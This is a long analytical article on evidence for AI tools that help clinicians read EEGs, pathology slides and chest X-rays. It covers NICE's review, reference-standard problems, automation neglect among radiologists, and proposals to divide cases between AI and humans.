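NICE found five studies of how accurately people read EEGs with the software's help, all from outside the UK. Some reported similar or better accuracy and some reported lower sensitivity. For NeuroWorks and BioEP, it found only tests of the software without a clinician, and BioEP had just one accuracy study. NICE also noted that people with learning disabilities, neurodevelopmental conditions and other conditions that make an EEG hard to interpret seemed to be underrepresented in the training data, or that the developers hadn't reported on them. This could be a particular problem for BioEP, which measures background activity and did much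 worse on recordings with nonspecific abnormalities.

Because there was so little evidence, the economic model was based largely on expert opinion. The modellers assumed that the software would raise sensitivity by 0.1%, and they used experts' estimates of reading times and the share of EEGs that are abnormal. They also assumed that everyone whose EEG pointed to epilepsy would be diagnosed and given a year of medication, although NICE says that doctors currently base the decision on the whole assessment. The reading software was cost-effective in many of the scenarios in which it saved time, and BioEP was cost-effective if doctors without it were less accurate than in the main analysis. These results follow almost directly from the assumptions, and NICE called the case for cost-effectiveness uncertain.

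Better data on all of these points would not change NICE's most important argument, which is that the unmet need has more to do with access to specialists who diagnose and treat epilepsy than with the speed of reading EEGs. Patients do need faster diagnosis, and the wait for a routine EEG ranges from a few weeks to 12 months. But the supply of these specialists also varies around the country, and a patient whose EEG comes back early may still wait a long time to see one. A specialist can also diagnose epilepsy and start treatment without an EEG.

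This is a strong objection to software whose main benefit is faster reading. The consultant neurophysiologist who saves two minutes on an EEG is generally not the neurologist with the long waiting list, so the time saved doesn't create more appointments. The objection applies less neatly to BioEP. If a score could spare some patients a second EEG and an extra clinic visit, or get the right patients seen sooner, it would make better use of the NHS's existing specialists. NICE accepted that prioritising EEGs might shorten the time to diagnosis and asked for data on it. In June 2026, its evidence was a simulation with old recordings and two reviewers' opinions about second seizures.

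## AI that reads EEGs on which experts disagree

Unlike BioEP, most EEG software looks for the same seizures and abnormal waves as human readers. Developers test it by comparing its answers with experts' answers, so when experts disagree, a program's test result depends partly on which experts the developers asked.

For some patients, doctors can get a better reference standard than expert consensus by filming them during a long EEG until a typical attack happens, or by following them for years. But *The indispensable human factor in EEG-based artificial intelligence* (Nascimento and Westover, 2026) points out that such data exist only for selected patients, so expert consensus often becomes the standard by default. Experts also label nearly all the recordings from which the programs learn. Developers of language models can dilute labelling errors with billions of examples, but EEG programs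 typically learn from tens of thousands of recordings or fewer, which Nascimento and Westover consider far too few to compensate for inconsistent labels.

### Four cases or eighteen

Status epilepticus is a seizure that lasts so long, or seizures that return so often, that the patient needs emergency treatment. Some patients have no convulsions, so doctors can recognise the condition only from an EEG. The diagnosis then requires about ten minutes of continuous seizure activity, or seizures that total at least 12 minutes in an hour. The condition can injure the brain if doctors miss it, but treatment can also harm patients who don't have it.

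In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) examined 604 EEG recordings from three US hospital systems. Staff made the recordings with a ten-electrode headband from Ceribell, which employs some of the authors. Five specialists read every recording and two more read 382 of them, all without the patient's history.

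By majority vote, eight patients had status epilepticus. The researchers then applied the traditional standard, agreement between two of three experts, to every possible trio of the five experts who had read all the EEGs. The number of cases ranged from 4 to 18, depending on the trio. One expert recognised only one of the eight majority cases and flagged nobody else, while another recognised all eight but also flagged 14% of the remaining patients.

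By a simpler measure, the specialists nevertheless seem to agree well, though mostly that status epilepticus was absent. At least 80% of them gave the same answer on 582 of the 604 recordings, and that answer was "no" for 580. A majority answered "yes" on eight recordings, but only two of those reached 80% agreement, and four were decided by a single vote.

Ceribell's program, Clarity, flagged 43 recordings, including seven of the eight majority cases, giving a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 93.9%. A specialist's own vote helps to form the majority, so the researchers also compared each specialist and the program with the majority of the *other* specialists. The specialists' median sensitivity was then 60% and the program's was 100%, but the program's specificity was lower (93.5% against 98.7%). Each of these sensitivities is based on between three and eight patients. A lower threshold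 for flagging recordings would probably produce the same pattern, so the results don't show that the program is better at telling the cases apart.

Of the program's 43 flags, 36 were false alarms by the majority standard. Alsherbini and colleagues object to that label because most of these patients had abnormal EEGs that deserved attention. Three had short seizures, 17 had patterns associated with seizures, and 13 had marked slowing. Their objection is reasonable if specialists only use the flags to decide which recordings to read first. It is less convincing if a doctor with no EEG training starts treatment because of a flag, since slowing is common in very ill patients and is not in itself a reason to give anti-seizure drugs.

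### Is a stable reader a good reader?

One specialist usually reads each EEG, so a patient's treatment can depend on who is on duty. Alsherbini and colleagues argue that a program could reduce this element of chance because it gives the same recording the same reading every time and stays fairly close to the majority reading among specialists. A hospital could also compare specialists' readings with the program's to find those who differ unusually from their colleagues. The researchers add that this consistency may be no advantage if the program systematically reports too many cases or too few.

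Part of their evidence for stability comes from an uneven comparison. Across the different trios, the middle half of the program's specificities ran from 93.6% to 94.1%, while the specialists' ran from 92.4% to 99.2%. But this compares one program with several people, some of whom flag patients much more readily than others. The specialist who flagged the most patients also looked stable on her own, with a specificity of 86.1% when her vote counted towards the majority and 85.4% when it did not. A fairer test would compare several companies' programs with several specialists, or ask each specialist to read the same recordings twice. The program would probably still do well on the second test, because epilepsy specialists in the study described earlier reversed 16% of their own diagnoses.

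A stable program that makes a mistake will also repeat it in every hospital that uses it, and running it again won't help. When a specialist mistakes the electrical noise from a patient's movement for a seizure, a colleague with a different habit may notice. Nascimento and Westover expect programs to have trouble with cases that are too rare to appear often in the training data, including noise that imitates a seizure and seizures with an unusual shape.

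A majority vote protects against some errors but makes others more likely. Suppose five specialists each have a 70% chance of reading a recording correctly, independently of one another. Their majority will be right 84% of the time. If the recording is so misleading that each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right 32% of the time, and adding two more specialists reduces this to 29%. If a program makes the same mistake as the majority, a test that compares the two will count the program's answer as correct.

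Alsherbini and colleagues had no follow-up data on the patients and didn't set out to measure accuracy against the truth. Some of the 36 "false alarms" may have been real cases, and some of the eight majority cases may not have been.

### SCORE-AI and a better standard

SCORE-AI is a program that separates normal routine EEGs from abnormal ones and sorts the abnormal ones into four categories, according to whether they show epileptiform activity and how widespread the abnormality is. Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence*, trained it on 30,493 recordings that 17 experts had labelled. They compared it with 11 experts on 100 recordings and with 14 experts on another 9,785. Its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across the categories, and the researchers judged its performance similar to the experts'.

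The researchers also tested SCORE-AI on 60 recordings from patients whose typical attacks doctors had captured on video and EEG, so the correct answer didn't depend on a vote. SCORE-AI was right in 88.3% of these cases and the majority of three experts in 83.3%, NeurologyLive reported. The program's sensitivity was 86.7% against the experts' 93.3%, and its specificity was 90% against 73.3%. *Rewiring the brain* (Kahlon, Umasuthan and Debnath, 2026) also gives these figures but mistakenly attributes them to the set of 100. The percentages fit 30 patients with epilepsy and 30 without, which would mean 53 correct answers for the program and 50 for the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

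The experts' mistakes are more informative than the difference in accuracy. In about eight of the 30 people whose attacks were not epileptic, most of the experts reported epileptiform activity. If the majority opinion had been the reference standard, these reports would have counted as correct, and a program that correctly reported no such activity would have been scored as wrong.

The 60 patients can't have been typical of a first-seizure clinic, because experts found epileptiform activity in 28 of the 30 with epilepsy, a far larger share than routine EEGs normally show. These recordings therefore test how well readers interpret suspicious waves, and a clinic couldn't expect the same sensitivity.

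MDedge reports that in a later test on data from elsewhere, SCORE-AI was 92% accurate and the human experts 94%, with no significant difference in any category. Kahlon and colleagues note that the researchers left the model unchanged for its external validation, but that most participants were over 15, although the program is meant for anyone older than three months. The FDA cleared version 2.0 of the commercial product, autoSCORE, in April 2025. According to the clearance text reproduced by Innolitics, it is cleared to help qualified practitioners who use their own judgement. The manufacturer is building the program into NeuroWorks, one of the products on which NICE asked for more research in its draft.

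Sándor Beniczky, one of the researchers, has suggested a larger role for SCORE-AI. The Hospitalist reported him saying that it could read EEGs where there are no experts, or select recordings for experts who have too many. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* also suggests that SCORE-AI and a program called SpikeNet are particularly suited to identifying EEGs free of epileptiform abnormalities. That use needs high sensitivity, because people may not look closely at a recording that the program has cleared. In the set of 60, SCORE-AI missed about four of the 30 people with epilepsy, and the experts' majority verdict missed two.

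### Showing the reader a similar recording

All these tests compared software with experts. An earlier paper, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), tested whether software helps people who are not experts. Its software, ProtoPMed-EEG, sorts short pieces of EEG from intensive care patients into seizures, four rhythmic or repeating patterns that can resemble seizures, and everything else. Specialists often disagree about these patterns. Among the 124 people who labelled the data, the average kappa between two raters was 0.42.

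The program supports its answer with examples. A neural network first converts each 50-second recording into a list of 1,275 numbers. During training, the program selects real recordings as prototypes, some typical of one category and others halfway between two. It then compares a new recording's numbers with those of each prototype by treating the two lists as directions in space and measuring the angle between them. A smaller angle means a closer match. The program adds up the matches, weighting each prototype by the categories it belongs to, and converts the totals into probabilities.

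In the experiment, users saw these probabilities as a bar chart, with a matching prototype beside the new recording so they could judge whether the two were alike. The program actually uses this comparison to reach its answer, which is an advantage over methods that try to reconstruct a model's reasoning afterwards. But it doesn't show what made the recordings similar, so users still have to work out whether the match came from the height of the waves, their spacing or something else.

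Eight people completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert. They classified the same 100 recordings in two sessions two weeks apart, one with the AI and one without, and the order of the sessions was random. Average accuracy was 47% without the AI and 71% with it, and all eight improved. Agreement between users, measured by kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.54. They took an average of 32 seconds per recording with the AI and 25 without it.

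The users seem to have converged mainly on correct answers. Two users gave the same answer 47% of the time without the AI and 62% with it. If their successes were independent, both would have been right about 22% of the time without it (0.47 × 0.47) and 50% with it, so agreement on wrong answers would have fallen from about 25% to 12%. This estimate is rough, because some recordings are easier than others for everybody.

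Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which the experts had agreed strongly. This made the reference standard more reliable but excluded the disputed recordings for which a clinician would most want help. The experiment also cannot show that the similar examples were useful, because nobody saw the bar chart alone. Users who simply copied the tallest bar would also have become more accurate and agreed with each other more often.

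When the researchers tested the program itself on 1,500 recordings from a second hospital, its average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85. No further test with clinicians seems to have followed. A newer prototype, UM-EEG, continues the idea of retrieving similar cases by finding patients whose brain activity changed in a similar way over time. *Between patterns and predictions* describes it as a research tool whose measure of similarity still needs testing against clinicians' judgement.

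### A comparison from lung pathology

Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, often have a better reference standard. During an operation they may have to judge a quickly frozen slice of tissue within minutes, and the final diagnosis, made later from carefully prepared tissue, shows whether they were right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this standard for frozen slices in a crossover trial of their program, PulmoFoundation. Eight pathologists read 658 cases of four kinds with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart.

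Kappa rose from 0.55 to 0.76, and accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. For frozen slices, kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.62 and accuracy from 76.8% to 88.0%. The pathologists' answers became more alike and also moved closer to a diagnosis based on better tissue. Their average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10. Accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points among less experienced pathologists and by 4.4 among senior ones.

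The pathologists would have been even more accurate if they had copied the program's answers. Those answers were wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI, or 2.3%, while the pathologists who saw them were wrong in about 8%. Most of the pathologists' remaining mistakes were therefore on cases the program got right.

Those 120 readings cover only 15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists. In 93 readings, the final diagnosis matched the program's mistake. That alone doesn't show widespread copying, because in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a correct answer to the program's wrong one. At most 39 of the 120 unaided answers were correct, so at least three in ten of the correct answers became wrong with the AI. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate that rate well, and some answers would have changed between two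 readings anyway.

### When an EEG result matters most

An epilepsy specialist normally reads the EEG together with the patient's history. McInnis, Ayub and colleagues (2023), in *Epilepsy diagnosis using a clinical decision tool and artificially intelligent electroencephalography*, tried to make this combination available to health workers with no specialist training. They reviewed the records of 205 adults who had had a routine EEG in Boston and built a points score from six items in the history:

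| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Convulsion or forced turning of the head | +3 |
| Confusion after the attack | +2 |
| History of neurological disease | +2 |
| More than one previous attack | +1 |
| History of heart disease | −1 |
| Signs of fainting or near-fainting | −3 |

A total of 1 or less meant a probability of epilepsy below 5%, and a total of 7 or more meant a probability above 95%. The score's AUROC was 0.86. McInnis and colleagues then added the result from SpikeNet, which detects epileptiform discharges, as either positive or negative.

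A positive result raised the probability most when the probability based on the history alone was near 30%. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of *L* raises the probability most from a starting point of 1/(1 + √*L*), so a peak at 30% suggests a ratio of about 5.4. That ratio would raise a probability of 30% to 70%, but one of 5% only to 22% and one of 90% only to 98%. The average risk at a first-seizure clinic is close to 30%.

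A negative SpikeNet result left the probability of epilepsy unchanged. The researchers had set the threshold to make a positive result as convincing as possible. A threshold that strict tends to flag few people, so most people with epilepsy may also test negative. Someone with a negative result would be a natural candidate for a score such as BioEP.

These figures probably overstate the tool's performance. In 44% of cases, the patient already had an established diagnosis of epilepsy at the time of the EEG. Doctors had often seen the EEG before settling the final diagnosis, so the EEG itself helped determine the diagnoses that the researchers used as their standard. The researchers also counted 43 people with no settled diagnosis as not having epilepsy, although doctors had prescribed or recommended anti-seizure medication for ten of them. McInnis and colleagues call the study a pilot and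 say that the tool needs testing on an independent group.

### Who gained from a score for functional seizures

People with functional seizures, which are nonepileptic attacks, wait an average of 8.6 years for the right diagnosis, and 80% take anti-seizure medication in the meantime, according to *Quantifying the impact of a computer-aided diagnostic score on the clinical diagnosis* (Kerr, McFarlane and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' Functional/Dissociative Seizures Likelihood Score estimates the probability of these attacks from the patient's history, without using the EEG. They tested it against video-EEG recordings of the patients' attacks, which avoids relying on a majority of experts for the correct diagnosis.

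The 163 readers included 17 epilepsy specialists, 19 general neurologists and 51 non-clinicians. They gave 1,142 readings of 117 real cases. For each case, a reader saw the written history and chose the most likely diagnosis, then saw the score and chose again. Afterwards the reader learned the correct answer. Before seeing the score, readers agreed with it only a little more than by chance (kappa 0.22), so the score could have given them new information.

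Kerr and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the readers into six groups by how they performed with and without the score:

| Group | Accuracy from history alone | Accuracy with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, highest | 75% | 72% |
| 2, near highest | 67% | 82% |
| 3, intermediate | 64% | 64% |
| 4, intermediate | 59% | 55% |
| 5, average | 41% | 60% |
| 6, poor | 28% | 27% |

Groups 2 and 5, which included 66% of the readers, improved by 12 to 15 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, but by 15 and 19 according to the table. The other groups had no significant net change.

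Formal training didn't reliably predict which readers gained from the score. Those who gained differed from the others in when they changed their minds. Readers in group 2 sometimes switched to the score's answer, but only when it was correct. In group 5, switching to correct answers raised accuracy by 21 points, and switching to wrong ones lowered it by 4. Readers in the intermediate groups changed their diagnosis more often than the best performers did, but with no net benefit. Group 1 may have trusted their own expertise too much to use the score, although it could have corrected some of their mistakes.

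Accuracy is a somewhat misleading measure here. The score alone was right 76% of the time. Only group 2 did better, and the difference was not statistically significant. But 85 of the 117 patients had epileptic seizures only, so a reader who gave that answer every time would have been right in 73% of cases, more than the 67% the epilepsy specialists averaged. That reader would also have missed everyone with functional seizures, the people the score is meant to find and send for video-EEG. The average group identified only 37% of them.

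The division into groups is also less reliable than it looks. The model used readers' results with the score to form the groups, so the groups were bound to differ somewhat when the researchers tested whether they had gained from the score. The median reader saw four cases, so one lucky change of mind could raise a reader's accuracy by 25 percentage points, and 28% of readers saw only one case. Readers with too few results to place elsewhere, including a good number of neurologists and epilepsy specialists, went into Group 5 by default. Kerr and colleagues recommend giving the score to clinicians who can use it well, but a hospital can't yet identify them in advance.

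## A chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists each read chest X-rays from 50 or 60 patients, with and without AI. This experiment, the one behind the formula for automation neglect, collected far more readings from each participant than the functional-seizure study did. The data are public in a dataset called Collab-CXR, and other researchers have since reanalysed them.

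### How the experiment worked

Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. Another 33 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% of all participants had used AI tools for radiology before. The 324 cases came from past patients of Stanford University's health system, none of whom had an earlier X-ray for comparison.

The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that a Stanford team published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image. Radiologists saw a list of its probabilities for each possible finding, with no marks on the image. Before they started, they read about its accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions and had to pass a short comprehension test.

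A radiologist saw each X-ray either by itself, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. She gave a probability for each finding by moving a slider. Unless she had ruled the finding out, she also said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The main analysis covers two broad findings. Airspace opacity is a pale area where something other than air fills part of the lung. Cardiomediastinal abnormality means that the heart or the central part of the chest looks abnormal. Five chest specialists from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, provided the reference standard. By their averaged opinion, 14.7% of the answers for these two findings should have been "present".

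The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same case twice. This rules out memory effects, but it can't show how a radiologist's assessment of a particular case changed between conditions. In the second, the VinMec radiologists read the same 60 cases in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then again with it, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from the effect of a second look.

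The VinMec radiologists seem to have forgotten the AI's answers within two weeks. Their estimates moved towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

### An accurate program that did not help on average

CheXpert's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its probabilities with the radiologists' gave an AUROC of 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities contained information that the program's did not.

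Seeing the AI's probabilities did not detectably change the accuracy of the radiologists' estimates. With the X-ray alone, their estimates were on average 22.6 percentage points from the reference, which counts each finding as either absent (0%) or present (100%). With the AI, they were 0.3 points further away, with a standard error of 0.4. Clinical history brought them 0.9 points closer.

The AI didn't save time either, as radiologists took about 4% longer with it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which reuses the data, also finds longer times with AI and notes that these times include reading the AI's output and entering answers. Radiologists have to do both even if they accept all of the AI's probabilities.

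The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. The average gap between their probability and the AI's fell by 18%, from about 21 percentage points to about 17. The AI improved their estimates when it gave a finding a very low probability, but made them worse when its score was in the middle of the range. It also improved the estimates of radiologists who were unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who were already confident that the finding was absent.

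The harm is harder to explain than the lack of benefit. Extra information can't make someone who uses it correctly do worse on average, so a radiologist who does worse when the AI gives a middling score must be using those scores badly.

### How an ideal reader would combine the evidence

An ideal reader multiplies her own odds that a condition is present by the likelihood ratio of the AI's output among patients who look to her like this one, because her estimate already includes part of what the AI detects in the image. A careless reader uses the ratio among all patients, as if she had never looked at the X-ray.

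Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without AI to estimate how radiologists actually behaved. They took each radiologist's probability without AI as a measure of her own evidence, and trained a program to predict the reference from both her probabilities and the AI's. They compared the program's predictions with her own odds to get the likelihood ratio that an ideal reader would use. For the careless reader's ratio, they compared the AI's odds with how common the finding was overall.

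Finally, the researchers found the weights that best reproduced the probabilities radiologists gave after seeing the AI's output. A single reading of an X-ray is a noisy measure of what a radiologist knows, since she might have given a slightly different probability on another day. The researchers corrected for this using other radiologists' readings of the same case.

The careless reader's ratio fitted the radiologists' answers much better than the ideal one. With that ratio, the weight on the AI (*b*) was 0.26 and the weight on the radiologist's own odds (*d*) was 0.88. Radiologists therefore mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. They also showed automation neglect, giving the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve.

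Automation neglect alone would have done no harm. A radiologist who weighs her own evidence correctly but gives the AI's too little weight still adjusts her assessment in the right direction, though not far enough. Any resulting change in her decision is one that a radiologist who weighed both correctly would also have made. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is more dangerous because it can shift her assessment in the wrong direction.

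### A correct and an incorrect update

Suppose that 15% of all patients have an airspace opacity, and that the AI's scores are well calibrated across all patients. A radiologist has 100 patients with a faint shadow whom she puts at 30%, and she is right about them as a group: 30 have an opacity and 70 don't. The AI gives these patients one of three scores:

| AI score | Patients with an opacity | Patients without | Correct new estimate | Her estimate, using the fitted weights |
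|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 28 | 10% | 23% |
| 30% | 9 | 35 | 20% | 37% |
| 70% | 18 | 7 | 72% | 48% |

The patient counts are invented, but the last column uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated. In the top and bottom rows, the radiologist moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough. In the middle row, she raises it when she should lower it. The score of 30% looks like evidence for an opacity because it is twice the overall rate of 15%. But she has already seen the shadow, and among patients with such a shadow, most of those who have an opacity get a score above 30%.

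Her mistake could change what happens to the patient. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the typical radiologist treats a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed finding, so it makes sense to recommend follow-up once the probability passes about a third. The 44 patients in the middle row were below this threshold and should have stayed below it, but the radiologist now recommends follow-up for all of them.

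The real radiologists showed the same pattern. When the AI's score was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities with AI than without, while an ideal reader would have given lower ones. The researchers also sorted all the assessments by what the two likelihood ratios implied:

| What a reader who treats the AI as independent evidence would do | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the reference with AI |
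|---|---|---|
| Move the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Move the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further |
| Move the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points further |

Weighted by their shares of the assessments, these changes average 0.2 points further from the reference, which is almost no change. The AI appeared not to help on average because large gains in a quarter of the assessments offset smaller losses in the rest.

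The evidence for double-counting is stronger than the evidence for neglect. The figure of 0.26 depends on taking the radiologists' stated probabilities at face value. In one check, the researchers replaced each probability a radiologist gave without AI with the rate at which the finding was present when radiologists gave that answer. The AI then received almost the same weight as the radiologist's own odds (0.60 and 0.64). That version seems to fit the data less well, so it doesn't refute the main estimate. The model in which radiologists treat the AI as independent evidence did best in both versions.

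### Did the radiologists agree more?

The average judgement moved about four points closer to the AI's, but this doesn't show that radiologists moved closer to each other.

Agarwal and colleagues don't report the spread between radiologists with and without AI, so their results don't show whether the AI made radiologists more consistent. Their model gives some reason to doubt that it did. In the model, as in the BioEP example, a shared score multiplies everybody's odds by the same factor, which leaves the differences between their log odds unchanged. Only a value of *d* below 1 can reduce those differences. A value of 0.88 would shrink them by 12%, but when the researchers included all the findings with AI predictions, *d* was 1.07, which would widen them slightly.

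This evidence is indirect, but the public data would allow a direct measurement. In the first version of the experiment, an average of about 15 radiologists read each case with AI and another 15 read it without.

With AI support, radiologists who were unsure made fewer incorrect recommendations, but those who saw a mid-range AI score made more. The paper reports these effects for subgroups but not the share of all recommendations that changed.

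"Incorrect" is also a harsh word for some of these recommendations. Radiologists recommended treatment or follow-up for 31% of the findings they assessed, about twice the share that the experts considered present. Recommending follow-up for a finding with a 40% probability is sensible, but the researchers counted it as an error if the experts' average probability was below 50%.

### Which radiologists gained?

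When assessing the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI. In 2024 Feiyang Yu and colleagues, including all four of the original researchers, analysed data from 140 of the radiologists to see whether those who benefit could be identified in advance. They found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would improve.

A radiologist who happens to do badly on her cases without AI will look unskilled. She will probably do better by chance on the cases with AI, so she will also seem to have gained from it. Weak radiologists could then appear to benefit most, even from an AI that did nothing. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring each radiologist's skill and her gain on different cases.

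Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, adapted this method to all 227 radiologists and did find predictors. He used all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability and converted each of the radiologists' estimates into a yes-or-no answer, with 50% as the cutoff. Mean accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of about one correct answer in every 190, or one for every 13 X-rays.

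As in the functional-seizure study, accuracy is a misleading measure here. According to the prevalence figures in the original paper, only about 6% of these answers should have been "yes", so a radiologist who answered "no" every time would have been about 94% accurate. A small rise in accuracy could therefore come entirely from fewer false alarms.

Martin found that radiologists gained more from the AI if they were less accurate or better calibrated, by which he means that their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. If two radiologists are both right 90% of the time, and one is on average 91% sure of her answers while the other is 98% sure, the first is better calibrated. A radiologist whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 percentage points more than an equally calibrated colleague, and one whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained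 0.49 points more than an equally accurate colleague.

The two analyses conflict less than they appear to. When Martin looked at accuracy alone, its link with the gain from advice narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), which is close to what Yu and colleagues had found. The link was twice as strong, and clear, when he also included calibration. Martin's estimates imply a correlation of about 0.7 between accuracy and calibration, so the less accurate radiologists also tended to be worse at judging how often they were right. They had more to gain from advice but were probably worse at knowing when to take it, and these effects largely cancel unless the analysis separates them.

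The analyses also used different measures. Yu and colleagues used AUROC and how far a radiologist's probability was from the experts'. Martin counted only whether the radiologist's answer was on the correct side of 50%. If the AI raises her estimate for a healthy patient from 5% to 30%, her estimate moves 25 percentage points further from the truth, but Martin's measure doesn't change. Middling AI scores cause this kind of error, so his measure probably misses some of the harm that Agarwal and colleagues found.

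The remaining difference is that Yu and colleagues left out the radiologists who saw the AI only on a second look at each case. In Martin's analysis, that group showed the strongest link between calibration and gain, but its gains include any effect of looking twice. Martin also repeated the analysis on 140 radiologists who may be the ones in the earlier study. Both links were in the same direction as before, but neither was statistically significant.

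Even if Martin is right, a hospital could do little with his result. The gain varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, much larger than the differences he could predict. When radiologists had the clinical history, as they usually do at work, the link with calibration was weaker and no longer significant. He hadn't registered the analysis in advance, and he was testing a pattern he and his co-authors had earlier found in non-experts.

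### Should the AI and the radiologist divide the cases?

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's score with their own reading, hospitals could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues worked out a rule that uses the AI's score to send each case to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with AI. The rule balances the cost of wrong decisions against the cost of a radiologist's time, which they put at $10 per case.

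For airspace opacity, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. At higher costs, radiologists should decide the cases where the AI's prediction is uncertain. They would be involved in only 51% of cases however high the cost, and in most of those they would do better without seeing the AI's score. The version of the rule with the fewest costly errors would also save $4.90 of the $10 compared with having radiologists read every case unaided.

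This result depends on the radiologists' mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists using AI, though 21% would still go to the AI alone even if a missed finding cost $10,000. Teaching radiologists to use the scores better is therefore the alternative to dividing the cases. The experiment didn't test this, because its participants never learned which of their answers were right.

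Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the four researchers, and the physician Eric Topol argued more broadly for separate roles in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. According to the Radiological Society of North America's summary, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they propose dividing cases by complexity and clarity, with some going to both the AI and a radiologist. They also suggest dividing the work on a single case. The AI could gather the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the image, or write the report afterwards. They argue that merging the AI's work with the radiologist's can lead to both automation neglect and automation bias, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

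The experiment supports dividing cases between AI and radiologists more directly than it supports dividing the steps within a case, because nobody in it used AI to prepare a history or write a report. Rajpurkar and Topol ask for pilot programmes in real clinics. They are also waiting for general systems, and Rajpurkar told RSNA "we're not there yet" with systems that can handle routine tasks and draft reports.

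A fixed rule would also become outdated when a hospital's circumstances changed. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program. It learns from past readings how people respond to AI output, then decides for each case whether to involve a person and what to show them. A hospital could change the value it places on a radiologist's time without retraining the program. In tests that included Collab-CXR, the program did about as well as the alternatives or better.

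### Objections to dividing the cases

CheXpert was already four years old when Agarwal and colleagues released the first version of their paper in July 2023. A more accurate program should decide more cases alone, so the percentages above are out of date. It might also be a better assistant, because it would give fewer middling scores. But radiologists would still have to work out how much of its evidence they already had, and they couldn't do that from a probability alone. A program that marks the image might help, because a radiologist could check whether the mark fell on a shadow she had already noticed. The experiment didn't test this, because it showed radiologists only probabilities.

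The reference standard is a bigger problem for the case for automation. When the researchers replaced the five experts with the average opinion of the other participants, the share of radiologists the AI outperformed fell from 78% to between 43% and 48%, which is about average. Neither standard is clearly better, because the experts are more specialised but there were only five of them, while the other participants' average pools about 16 readings per case.

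The finding that the AI didn't help on average depends less on the choice of standard. Across the alternative standards, its estimated effect on radiologists ranged from an improvement of 0.6 points to a decline of 1.9 points. A hospital can be fairly confident that showing these scores to radiologists would do little good, but much less confident that the program should replace them. The cases also came from Stanford, where CheXpert was developed, so the program might do worse at other hospitals.

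Agarwal and colleagues have good evidence that the radiologists in their experiment tried as hard as they would with real patients. The participants disagreed with the experts on 19.4% of the main findings, the same rate as the radiologists who originally read these X-rays at Stanford. The chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy also made no significant difference.

Recorded readings can't show how radiologists would behave after months with the program. Radiologists might learn which scores to trust, or they might stop checking. They would also know how the hospital was dividing the cases, and a radiologist who knows that the AI has already taken the easy ones may expect disease in the rest and read them differently. The rule therefore needs a trial in a working hospital.

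The rule is also hard to use in practice because it handles one finding at a time. Suppose the AI could decide 49% of cases for each of two unrelated findings. It could then decide both for only 24% of patients, and a radiologist would have to open the other 76% of the X-rays. With 15 findings, she would open nearly all of them, and most of the saving would disappear.

A hospital could avoid this by letting the AI clear only X-rays that look normal in every respect, which is one of the uses RSNA mentions. CheXpert would have been poorly suited to this. It also estimated the probability that each X-ray was abnormal in any way, and the paper's breakdown of those estimates starts at 20%, so it seems to have rated few X-rays, if any, as very likely to be normal.

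## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, but clinicians can also make mistakes by following an AI's wrong advice. Some of the most detailed evidence concerns acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs no longer take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways that mostly affects smokers. All three cause breathlessness, and a patient may have any combination of them, or none.

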